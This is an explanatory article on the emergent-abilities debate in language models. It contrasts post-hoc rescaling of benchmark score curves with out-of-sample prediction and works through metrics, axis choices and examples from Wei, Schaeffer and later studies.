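# Out-of-sample prediction versus post-hoc rescaling of performance curves

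## Performance curves, metrics and the claim of emergent abilities

Post-hoc rescaling and out-of-sample prediction are two ways of showing that an AI system's progress on a task follows a regular pattern. In post-hoc rescaling, an analyst who has already seen the scores of a series of models picks a transformation or a different metric that puts those scores on a smooth curve or straight line. Out-of-sample prediction means predicting another model's score before anyone knows it. The two can look the same on a chart because both can produce points close to a line. The difference became important in the dispute over emergent abilities, which are skills that small language models lack and larger ones have, often after a long stretch of flat scores.

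### What a scaling curve plots

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then changes the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability.

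Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Researchers usually report the same quantity on text kept out of training, so that memorised passages do not lower it.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at roughly six operations per parameter per training token. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model as of December 2026 is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is about 3,000 times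 the figure for GPT-3. The research nonprofit Epoch AI compiles these estimates, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch's 90% ranges as a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for the speculative estimates.

A scaling curve plots performance against model size, training compute or training loss. When the measure of performance is the loss on general text, the curve is remarkably regular. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, meaning that multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.050), or 89%, of the loss. Halving the loss at that rate would take about a million times the compute. Many later versions add a floor that no amount of compute can get below:

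L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

Here C is compute, L∞ is the floor, α is the exponent and A is a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this formula as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ are evenly spaced. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the loss has a floor, the line is straight only after the floor is subtracted. Charts of task scores usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis and the score on a linear axis from 0 to 100%. The shape of a curve therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when the metric stays the same.

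The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, so its chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, is 25%. The chance level is close to zero when the model must write out the answer to a sum. The number of questions limits a benchmark's resolution, meaning how low a success rate it can measure. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring exactly 0 on a test of 100 questions.

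### Scoring an answer

A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and two metrics can score the same output very differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) uses the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. Suppose a model answers 2724. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so this answer scores 0. Token edit distance counts the tokens that one must change, add or remove to reach the right answer. If each digit is a token, the distance here is 1.

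An answer of 1111 would also earn 0 under exact match, but its edit distance from the correct answer, 9724, is 4. Edit distance therefore separates answers with one wrong digit from answers with several, but it ignores the size of the numerical error. Berti and colleagues object that 2724, which is off by 7,000, gets the same edit distance as 9725, which is off by 1. The measure also depends on how the model tokenizes numbers. If 9724 were a single token, any other single-token answer would be at distance 1, and the metric would be no finer than exact match.

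Multiple-choice questions allow another kind of partial credit, because the model assigns each option a probability. Suppose a question has options A to D and A is correct. A smaller model assigns the options probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and a larger model assigns 0.38, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.10.

| Metric | Equal odds on all four | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (higher is better) | 0.25 on average | 0 | 1 |
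| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability of the right answer (higher is better) | −1.39 | −1.20 | −0.97 |

Multiple-choice accuracy is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the squared error between the probabilities and the truth, summed here over the options. For the smaller model it is 0.70² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.70. For two-option questions, many papers count only one option, which halves the score. The log-probability of the right answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to A, and does not depend on how the rest was divided among the other options. Between the two models, the probability of A rose by eight percentage points, which was enough to move A past B and raise accuracy from 0 to 1.

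### The claim of emergence

By 2022 it was clear that loss on general text fell predictably with scale, but less clear whether particular skills improved predictably too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, contrasted smooth general scaling with abrupt scaling on single tasks. Its clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, the small versions of DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion version scored 60%.

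They explained this by analogy with weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average. A single task is likewise a tiny part of everything a model does, so its results could plausibly depart from a smooth average. The analogy doesn't explain why performance would stay flat for a long stretch and then leap. The leaps also span wide gaps in compute. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter version used nearly 14 times the compute of the 13-billion one, with no version in between, so nobody can tell from these points whether the rise from 8% to 80% was a sudden jump or a steep but smooth climb.

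*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work has used. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, and adds that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". In the typical case it describes, scores stay near random up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above random. On a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10²³ for Google's LaMDA.

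One of their examples shows how easily a flat curve misleads. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the one-shot version, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. But more scale was enough, since Google's PaLM, a later model of the same general design, scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

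The threshold also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues noted that an ability first seen at one scale may later appear in smaller models.

Wei and colleagues also plotted the loss on the correct answers beside the usual score for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the wrong options gained probability along with the correct one, and accuracy rose substantially only once the probabilities of the correct and wrong options diverged. But Wei and colleagues concluded that the analysis did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

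### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, identified two properties in these descriptions: sharpness, a seemingly instant change from absent to present, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could foresee the scale at which the change occurs. The literature tends to conflate the two. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that most of the roughly 100 papers in one survey equate emergence with discontinuous appearance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), by contrast, criticizes the 2022 definition for giving the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent.

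Sharpness is a property of a curve plotted with a given metric and axes. BIG-Bench calculates it as the gap between the best and worst scores, divided by the square root of the median squared step from one model to the next, with a minus sign if the scores fall. Berti and colleagues give an example with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90%, where the gap is 85 and the median step is 10, so the sharpness is 8.5. The formula uses only observed scores and involves no forecast. It also does not account for how far apart the models are in compute.

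Defining unpredictability also requires a forecaster who knows the scores s(C) only up to some compute C₀ and must predict the score of a larger model at C*. The ratio C*/C₀ is the extrapolation distance, which is nearly 14 in the GPT-3 addition example. Strictly speaking, an ability is unpredictable from C₀ if no method using only the smaller models comes close to s(C*). Nobody can try every method, so the early studies supported a weaker claim, that simple ways of extending the score curve fail.

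A change can be sharp and still predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, observed a similar transition in language models. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters. With the share of biographies held fixed, models recalled almost nothing until they reached a certain size, after which accuracy rose rapidly past 60%. The transition also appears in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it.

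Their explanation is that a model's limited capacity goes wherever the next unit of it lowers the total loss most, and for a small model with few biographies in the mix, that is always the web text. From this they derived that the critical share of biographies should follow a power law in model size, and the measured thresholds did, both for the invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. They also fitted a power law to the number of training steps needed for 40% accuracy, using mixtures with at least 30% biographies, but it extrapolated less well. At 25%, the true number was more than 2.9 times the predicted number.

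Curves are often unpredictable even without a jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how the score changed as the loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Some of the rest improved suddenly, while others got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. On one test of common-sense questions, the curve changed direction in one research group's set-up but was smooth in another's. The 39% is the share of curves that lie close to a simple line, not the share of forecasts that succeeded. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it.

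Chance complicates both properties. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. The scaling curve was nearly straight for some seeds and jumped for others. At model sizes near the jump, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, and the proportion of successes mostly grew gradually with size. A forecaster could therefore predict the probability of success correctly and still be wrong about whether the one large model a developer trains will succeed.

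For safety, the predictability of a change in capability matters more than its sharpness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if a small increase in scale or training time can bring a new capability, tests on intermediate versions offer limited assurance about the final model. This is true of the tests, but developers have time to prepare for a sharp change if someone can calculate its threshold, and they may not have time if a gradual change comes unpredicted.

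In the best-known reply to the claim of emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of metric produces most of the reported jumps. They describe the curves they obtain under other metrics as "smooth, continuous, predictable". A chart can show that a curve is smooth and continuous, but the curve is predictable only if someone could have forecast its last points before they were there. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models that had already been built, so the smoothness of their curves does not establish that they were predictable beforehand. Wei and colleagues also had smooth curves for the loss on their six tasks, and still could not say when the scores would rise.

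## How rescaling straightens a curve that is already known

Schaeffer and colleagues turned reported jumps into smooth curves by scoring the same answers with a different metric. But every rising curve is straight on some scale, so finding such a scale after the curve is complete is weak evidence of anything.

Suppose a model of size x scores y = f(x), where f is strictly increasing, so a larger model always scores higher. Then f has an inverse, g, which takes a score and returns the size of the model that gets it. If an analyst plots g(y) against x instead of y, every point lies on a straight line, because g(f(x)) = x. The analyst has only changed the scale of the vertical axis, so a score of 60% is now plotted as the size of the model that scores 60%. This works whether scores rise suddenly or gradually with size.

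Real curves have only a few points, which leaves even more freedom. Suppose five models, each ten times the size of the one before, score 1, 2, 3, 60 and 61%. Let g turn these scores into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with straight segments in between. The rise from 3 to 60% now counts the same as the rise from 1 to 2%, and the five points form a straight line. To extend the line to a sixth model, the analyst needs the score that g turns into 6, but nothing in the data fixes g above 61%. The sixth model should score 62% if g(62) = 6, or 99% if g(99) = 6. Infinitely many increasing functions straighten the five known points, and some choice of function will give any sixth score above 61%. The first three scores would not have led anyone to this g either, because they are already straight, and extending them gives 4% for the fourth model, which scored 60%.

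Replacing scores with ranks also straightens a curve. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which presents a method for predicting missing benchmark scores, compares ranking with other transformations. Ranking puts the scores of many models on a common scale there, but on a scaling curve it would turn any five rising scores into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A sixth model that scored higher would get rank 6 no matter how much higher it scored.

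Rescaling cannot separate two equal scores, so a run of exact zeros stays flat whatever function is applied to the score.

### Five models on five scales

Analysts rarely draw g freehand. They usually pick from a short list of standard formulas, which narrows the choice without fixing the forecast. In this invented example, the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in size:

| Relative size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
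|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Exact match, five-token answers | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.607 |

The bottom row comes from a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use. A loss of 0.2 means the model gives the right token a probability of exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. If the five tokens are right or wrong independently, the chance that all five are right is exp(−5 × 0.2), or 0.368.

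Now suppose that an analyst has tested the first four models on 200 questions and wants to forecast the fifth. The smallest model very probably got nothing right, and zero has no logarithm, so the analyst drops it. That leaves 0.018, 0.135 and 0.368, to which the analyst fits a straight line against the logarithm of size, on each of five scales:

| Scale for the score s | R² of the line | Forecast for the fifth model |
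|---|---|---|
| log(−log s) | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Probit | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Logit, log(s / (1 − s)) | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Untransformed | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| log s | 0.96 | 1.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in the plotted values that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when the fit is perfect. The probit of a score between 0 and 1 is the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve that has that fraction of the area under the curve to its left.

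All five fits would look good on a chart. The plain log scale's forecast of 195% is clearly wrong because a score can't exceed 100%. The logit forecast of 79% is possible, but it is 18 percentage points too high. The untransformed scores have a lower R² than the logits but give a better forecast, although the R² values are not strictly comparable because the errors are measured on different scales.

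The log(−log) scale gives the right answer because the example is built so that −log(score) is five times the loss and the loss halves at every step. The logarithm of −log(score) therefore falls by 0.69 each time. An analyst who knew both facts could have chosen this scale before seeing any scores. Three noisy scores would not have been enough to identify it, because on a 200-question test, sampling error alone would often make points from a straight logit line look as curved as these do.

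Real data can also fail to single out one formula. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, follows AI agents through at least 12 hours of work on each of 134 tasks and plots their average best score against time. Four S-shaped formulas fit these curves almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.390 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. If s is the score as a share of the fitted ceiling, each formula is a straight line in log time on a different scale: logit, probit, log(−log s) or log(−log(1 − s)). A straight line through the untransformed scores fits clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. The data can therefore show that the curve is S-shaped, but "the choice cannot rest on fit" among the four formulas.

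The ByteDance team chose the logit version for its mechanism. They argue that the parts of a task an agent has already solved help it solve the rest, so progress is fastest when the agent has reached half of the attainable score. The log(−log s) curve is steepest at 37% of the ceiling and the log(−log(1 − s)) curve at 63%, so precise enough data could be evidence against the logit. The probit curve is also steepest at halfway, so the mechanism is the only reason to prefer the logit to it.

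The scale that straightens the curve in the invented example does not straighten every curve. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) plotted log(−log) of the success rate against log model size for eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual rule from examples. Five of the eight departed from a straight line. Some bent towards faster improvement, so a straight extrapolation from the smaller models would have been too low. A curve can bend the other way when an answer needs several steps and their failure rates fall at different speeds, because the step that improves most slowly increasingly limits the overall success rate.

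Better measurements do not always help. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest nears its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect early measurements would not be enough to distinguish them. A benchmark's ceiling is usually known to be 100%, which removes that uncertainty. But Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that have the same ceiling and the same first half, then approach the ceiling at very different speeds.

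### Four operations that people call rescaling

Discussions of emergence often lump together four operations that do different things to the information in a score.

An invertible transformation, such as the logit, keeps all the information in the scores. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* converts scores to a new scale, makes its prediction there and converts the result back to a percentage. For the logit and probit, it first moves scores slightly away from 0 and 100%, where both transformations are infinite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the inverse of the logit, an S-shaped curve, to link a model's capability to its score, on the grounds that it is about the simplest formula that levels off at both ends.

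The transformation preserves the order of the models but changes the size of the gaps between them. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95% halves the error rate, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.5%. These steps are equal on a logarithmic scale of error rates, but on the ordinary scale the first is ten times the second. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, both of whom benefit from better chips and algorithms. In a game without draws, a player with strength a beats a player with strength b in a / (a + b) of games. Strength can grow without limit, but the win rate against a fixed opponent cannot pass 100%. So the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up in win rate but may never catch up in strength, even though either number can be calculated from the other. Which gap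 matters depends on what the capability is for, not on how well a line fits the curve.

Scoring the same outputs with a new metric can permanently lose information. Suppose a model gives 100 answers of five tokens each, and 100 of the 500 tokens are wrong. If every answer contains one wrong token, exact match is 0%. If the errors fill 20 answers completely and the other 80 are perfect, exact match is 80%. When all the errors are substitutions, the average token edit distance is 1 in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of edit distance would not show whether the model gets none of the answers right or most of them. The independence formula would give an exact match of 0.8⁵, or 33%, in both cases. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's assumption is false, but they found that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

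Information is lost in the other direction too. An exact match of 0% is compatible with anything from 100 wrong tokens to 500, so an alternative metric can reveal progress that exact match hides. But the new metric may measure something nobody wants. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to critics by Wei, the first author of the original definition, gives the example of 15 + 23. The correct answer is 38, and 37 is closer to it than −2.591 is, but a user wants 38, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

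Finer resolution under the same metric adds information. A 200-question test cannot measure a score between 0 and 0.5%, but on 10,000 questions the smallest model in the invented example would get about three right. Its true score of 0.0003 would give the analyst a fourth point, which helps considerably in choosing between transformations. The R² of the logit line drops from 0.98 to 0.94, while the log(−log) line still fits perfectly. But finer resolution does not straighten the curve by itself, because 0.0003 looks the same as 0 on an ordinary axis. When Schaeffer and colleagues lengthened their arithmetic tests and found that small versions of GPT-3 beat chance, they plotted the scores on a logarithmic axis, which is also a transformation.

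Changing the horizontal axis moves the points sideways without changing any score. Plotting against training compute or parameter count gives similar curves, as Wei and colleagues noted in 2022, because most model families had increased both roughly in proportion. Switching between a linear and a logarithmic axis changes the curve a lot, and this choice became a separate dispute in 2023.

### The dispute over log and linear axes

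The economist Gary Smith argued against log axes using an invented straight line. In Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023), accuracy is 25 + 0.3X, where X is the number of parameters in billions. Models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 25.3, 28 and 55%. A log axis spaces these model sizes equally, so the curve appears nearly flat and then rises sharply, although each additional billion parameters adds the same 0.3 points. Readers objected that this line passes 100% at 250 billion parameters. Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (2023) replaced it with a curve of diminishing returns, which also appears to rise suddenly on a log axis. Smith called both graphs "sensible" and criticized only the impression the logarithmic one gives.

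Carter (2023), in *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*, applied the argument to GPT-3's arithmetic scores and found them "fairly linear" on a linear axis. Wei had already answered this objection by noting that the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis, though harder to read. He also defended the log axis as the natural default because developers scale models by multiplication. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times as many as the last. Wei also argued that even if someone filled in every size between two models, extending the flat part of the curve would not reveal where the rise begins.

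Both sides describe the picture correctly, because the curve's shape depends on how compute is plotted and neither axis is the true one. Fogelson and colleagues write accuracy as exp(−A × T × C^(−α)), where C is compute, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and A and α are constants. They point out that this formula, which is the one behind the five-model example, gives a very gradual S-curve when plotted against compute and a more abrupt one when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

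However, Carter's linear plot is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so all the smaller models fall in the first 7% of a linear axis. The other 93% is a single segment joining the last two points, which would be straight whatever their values.

Carter also extrapolated by fitting an exponential curve to the six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The curve gives 5.43% for the 13-billion model, which actually scored 7.1%. That is a fair result for a quick fit, but the actual score was already published, and the 13-billion model is less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit. Carter then suggests in the same article that the relationship may be a straight line after all. An exponential and a straight line in parameters soon diverge, so the two give very different predictions for a much larger model.

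The choice of axis matters most for extrapolation. In the invented example, the models of relative size 100 and 1,000 score 0.135 and 0.368. A straight line through them on a log axis gives 0.60 at size 10,000, which happens to be almost right. On a linear axis it gives 2.69, or 269%. A forecaster therefore needs to justify the axis by something other than the curve's appearance. One good reason to use a log axis for training compute is that loss falls by roughly the same proportion with every tenfold increase. *EdgeBench* offers a different reason to use one for the time an agent spends on a task. If each further level of difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities to search, and the agent searches at a constant rate, the level it reaches grows with the logarithm of time. The ByteDance team adds that this could fail where a task follows a fixed schedule, such as a daily refresh of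 its data.

### Bending a smooth curve into a jump

Rescaling can also turn a straight line into a jump. The analyst can put the jump at any score by choosing a function that is nearly flat on either side of that score.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created the appearance of a sudden ability in image models, where nobody had reported one. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For well-chosen cutoffs, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images as they grew.

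In one experiment, networks that read handwritten digits got credit only if they read every digit in a group correctly. Suppose three networks of increasing size read 80, 90 and 99% of single digits correctly. If the errors are independent, they get all ten digits in a group right 11, 35 and 90% of the time. Gains of 10 and 9 points become gains of 24 and 55 points. The networks are the same, so the steeper curve isn't evidence of a sudden change inside them. Likewise, a straight curve under some other metric wouldn't be evidence that a change was gradual.

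The steeper metric may still be the right one. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. Anyone who has measured the height can predict that rise. Many reasoning tasks are similar, because one wrong step can ruin the whole answer. But according to Windows on Theory, often nobody knows how to break such a task into parts that improve predictably, especially before a model has solved it.

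## The argument that emergent abilities are a product of the metric

The suspicion that steep metrics caused the reported jumps dates from the first reports. In 2022 Wei and colleagues warned that exact match on long answers could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden new ability. They called this at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only picks a label. They added that a harsh rule for scoring the final answer does not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than random. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into a mathematical model, drew five predictions from it and tested them. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

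### Four premises

The argument starts with a family of models whose loss on a task falls smoothly as the models grow, so that p, the probability of getting a token right, rises gradually towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law as an illustration, but the argument works for any smooth fall in the loss.

The established scaling laws, however, describe the average loss on general text, and a single task can depart from that average, as Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out. Models might even learn every skill abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly, as long as they learn different skills at different sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind, by Eric Michaud and others, and say it merits more study. Researchers therefore have to check whether models improve smoothly on a particular task.

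Exact match exaggerates part of the gradual rise in per-token accuracy, p. If errors are independent, the exact-match rate on an answer of K tokens is about p^K, while the token edit distance is about K × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. A 50% exact-match rate requires p to be 0.50 for a one-token answer, 0.87 for five tokens and 0.97 for twenty.

Multiple choice needs a separate explanation, because the model makes only one choice per question and no errors compound. The reply to the point about classification tasks is that the score on a question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others. But a benchmark score averages many questions, so it rises gradually if they flip at different model sizes. The average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

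The other two premises are about limited data. Small tests record low success rates as zero, and when a family has few large models, a gradual rise between two distant sizes looks like one steep step. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the metric the main cause of apparent jumps and small test sets a secondary one.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned version, InstructGPT, at the four sizes the public could query in March 2023: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The same outputs were then scored by exact match and by token edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Edit-distance scores improved steadily across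 the four sizes, as Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted.

They also predicted how the length of the answer would affect each metric. A model that gets each digit right half the time should get 50% of one-digit answers, 25% of two-digit answers and about 3% of five-digit answers fully right, a geometric decline. Its average number of wrong digits should rise roughly in a straight line, from 0.5 to 1 to 2.5. The outputs approximately followed both patterns. This is better evidence for compounding than the smooth curve is, because the prediction specified a particular pattern in advance and many others were possible.

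The smooth curve is drawn through four points. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and most of the rise in exact match occurs between those two models, so the chart has the same weakness as Carter's linear plot. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not use the three smaller models to forecast the performance of the largest.

Their test of resolution avoids the usual complaint about switching metrics, because it keeps exact match and only adds questions. They predicted that small models that seemed to score zero would actually score slightly above it. On the larger test sets, all the models beat chance on both tasks, and accuracy again fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer.

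This result undermines the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability, at least in a strict sense. But beating chance takes little skill here. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take about 18,000 values, so a model that can estimate only the rough size of the answer will beat a blind guess. Small positive scores are more useful to a forecaster than zeros, but the experiment did not test whether extrapolating from them would have come close to the 175-billion-parameter model's score.

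### The BIG-Bench survey

Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were closed to outside researchers at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, it should do so under every reasonable metric. BIG-Bench's sharpness formula flagged possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because these were only candidates, they also examined a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. The abilities on that list appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them.

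The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If 90% of all the curves used them, 92% of the jumps would be close to what one would expect if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues do not compare the two metrics' share of the jumps with their share of all the curves, but they point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others.

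They also suggest that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. Even with the smaller total, if noise produced a convincing jump in one curve out of 10,000, about nine curves would show one. But flukes are a poor explanation for the arithmetic jumps, because GPT-3 and LaMDA both showed them.

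The second BIG-Bench test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump under multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a falling Brier score need not mean progress on the task. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. On this view, a fall in the Brier score on four-option questions counts as progress only below 0.75. A family of models that only became less overconfident would produce a smooth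 curve above 0.75, and that curve would not help predict the later rise in accuracy.

In the last set of tests, on vision models, the researchers made jumps appear on purpose. Besides the image-reconstruction and digit-reading networks, they trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Giving credit only for fully correct sequences again turned a gradual rise into an apparent jump. Harsh metrics can therefore produce apparent jumps in several kinds of network, but this doesn't establish that they did so in any particular language model.

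### What the researchers predicted

All five predictions concern models that already existed, and none gives the score of a model that had yet to be trained. Three are about how GPT-3's arithmetic scores will change under another metric, on a larger test or with longer answers. The other two are that jumps on BIG-Bench will cluster under steep metrics and that LaMDA's will vanish under a smoother one. The predictions could still have failed, and the one about larger test sets concerned measurements that the researchers had not yet made.

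*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a protocol that adds the out-of-sample prediction missing from post-hoc rescaling. Researchers would score a series of models with both the original metric and a continuous one. They would then fit the continuous curve using only models from before the jump, predict the scale at which the original score should rise sharply, and compare that prediction with the observed jump.

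Schaeffer made a broader claim in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, than in the published paper. He said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". A smooth curve for arithmetic in four existing models can't support a conclusion that broad. The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and claims only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. The article also describes an earlier version of the survey, in which 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence.

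### Whether a smoother metric answers the right question

Wei's reply went beyond the example of 15 + 23, where only 38 is acceptable. He wants benchmarks to reward the behaviour that users need, because researchers work to raise benchmark scores. On this view, it matters just as much that correct answers appear only at larger scale, even if partial credit rises smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They say that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers a steep metric may need a very large test set. The two positions are compatible so far, because a forecaster could follow the smooth metric while users judge the model by exact match, provided that the forecaster can convert smooth-metric scores into exact-match scores.

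Wei agreed that a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it allowed researchers to predict exact match. He suggested that they might use small models to forecast a large model's loss on the task, then convert the loss into an exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. Schaeffer and others took up the problem in a 2024 paper. More recent work has made progress on the related task of choosing between training datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that, across 25 datasets, likelihood-based scores made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute.

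The results in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (January 2025) support both sides. The researchers tested 19 models on Korean problems that require a chain of steps. Scores were close to zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, then rose sharply. They left out the five best models, fitted a straight line to the rest for each step, and used these lines to predict how the top five would do. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last.

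In one group of problems, the last step is a simple division, a skill not limited to the largest models. The researchers conclude that errors accumulated over the earlier steps, which is the compounding that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. But the last step gives the answer, and the smooth trend gave the wrong forecast for that step. To forecast it correctly, the researchers would have needed a formula for how errors carry over from one step to the next.

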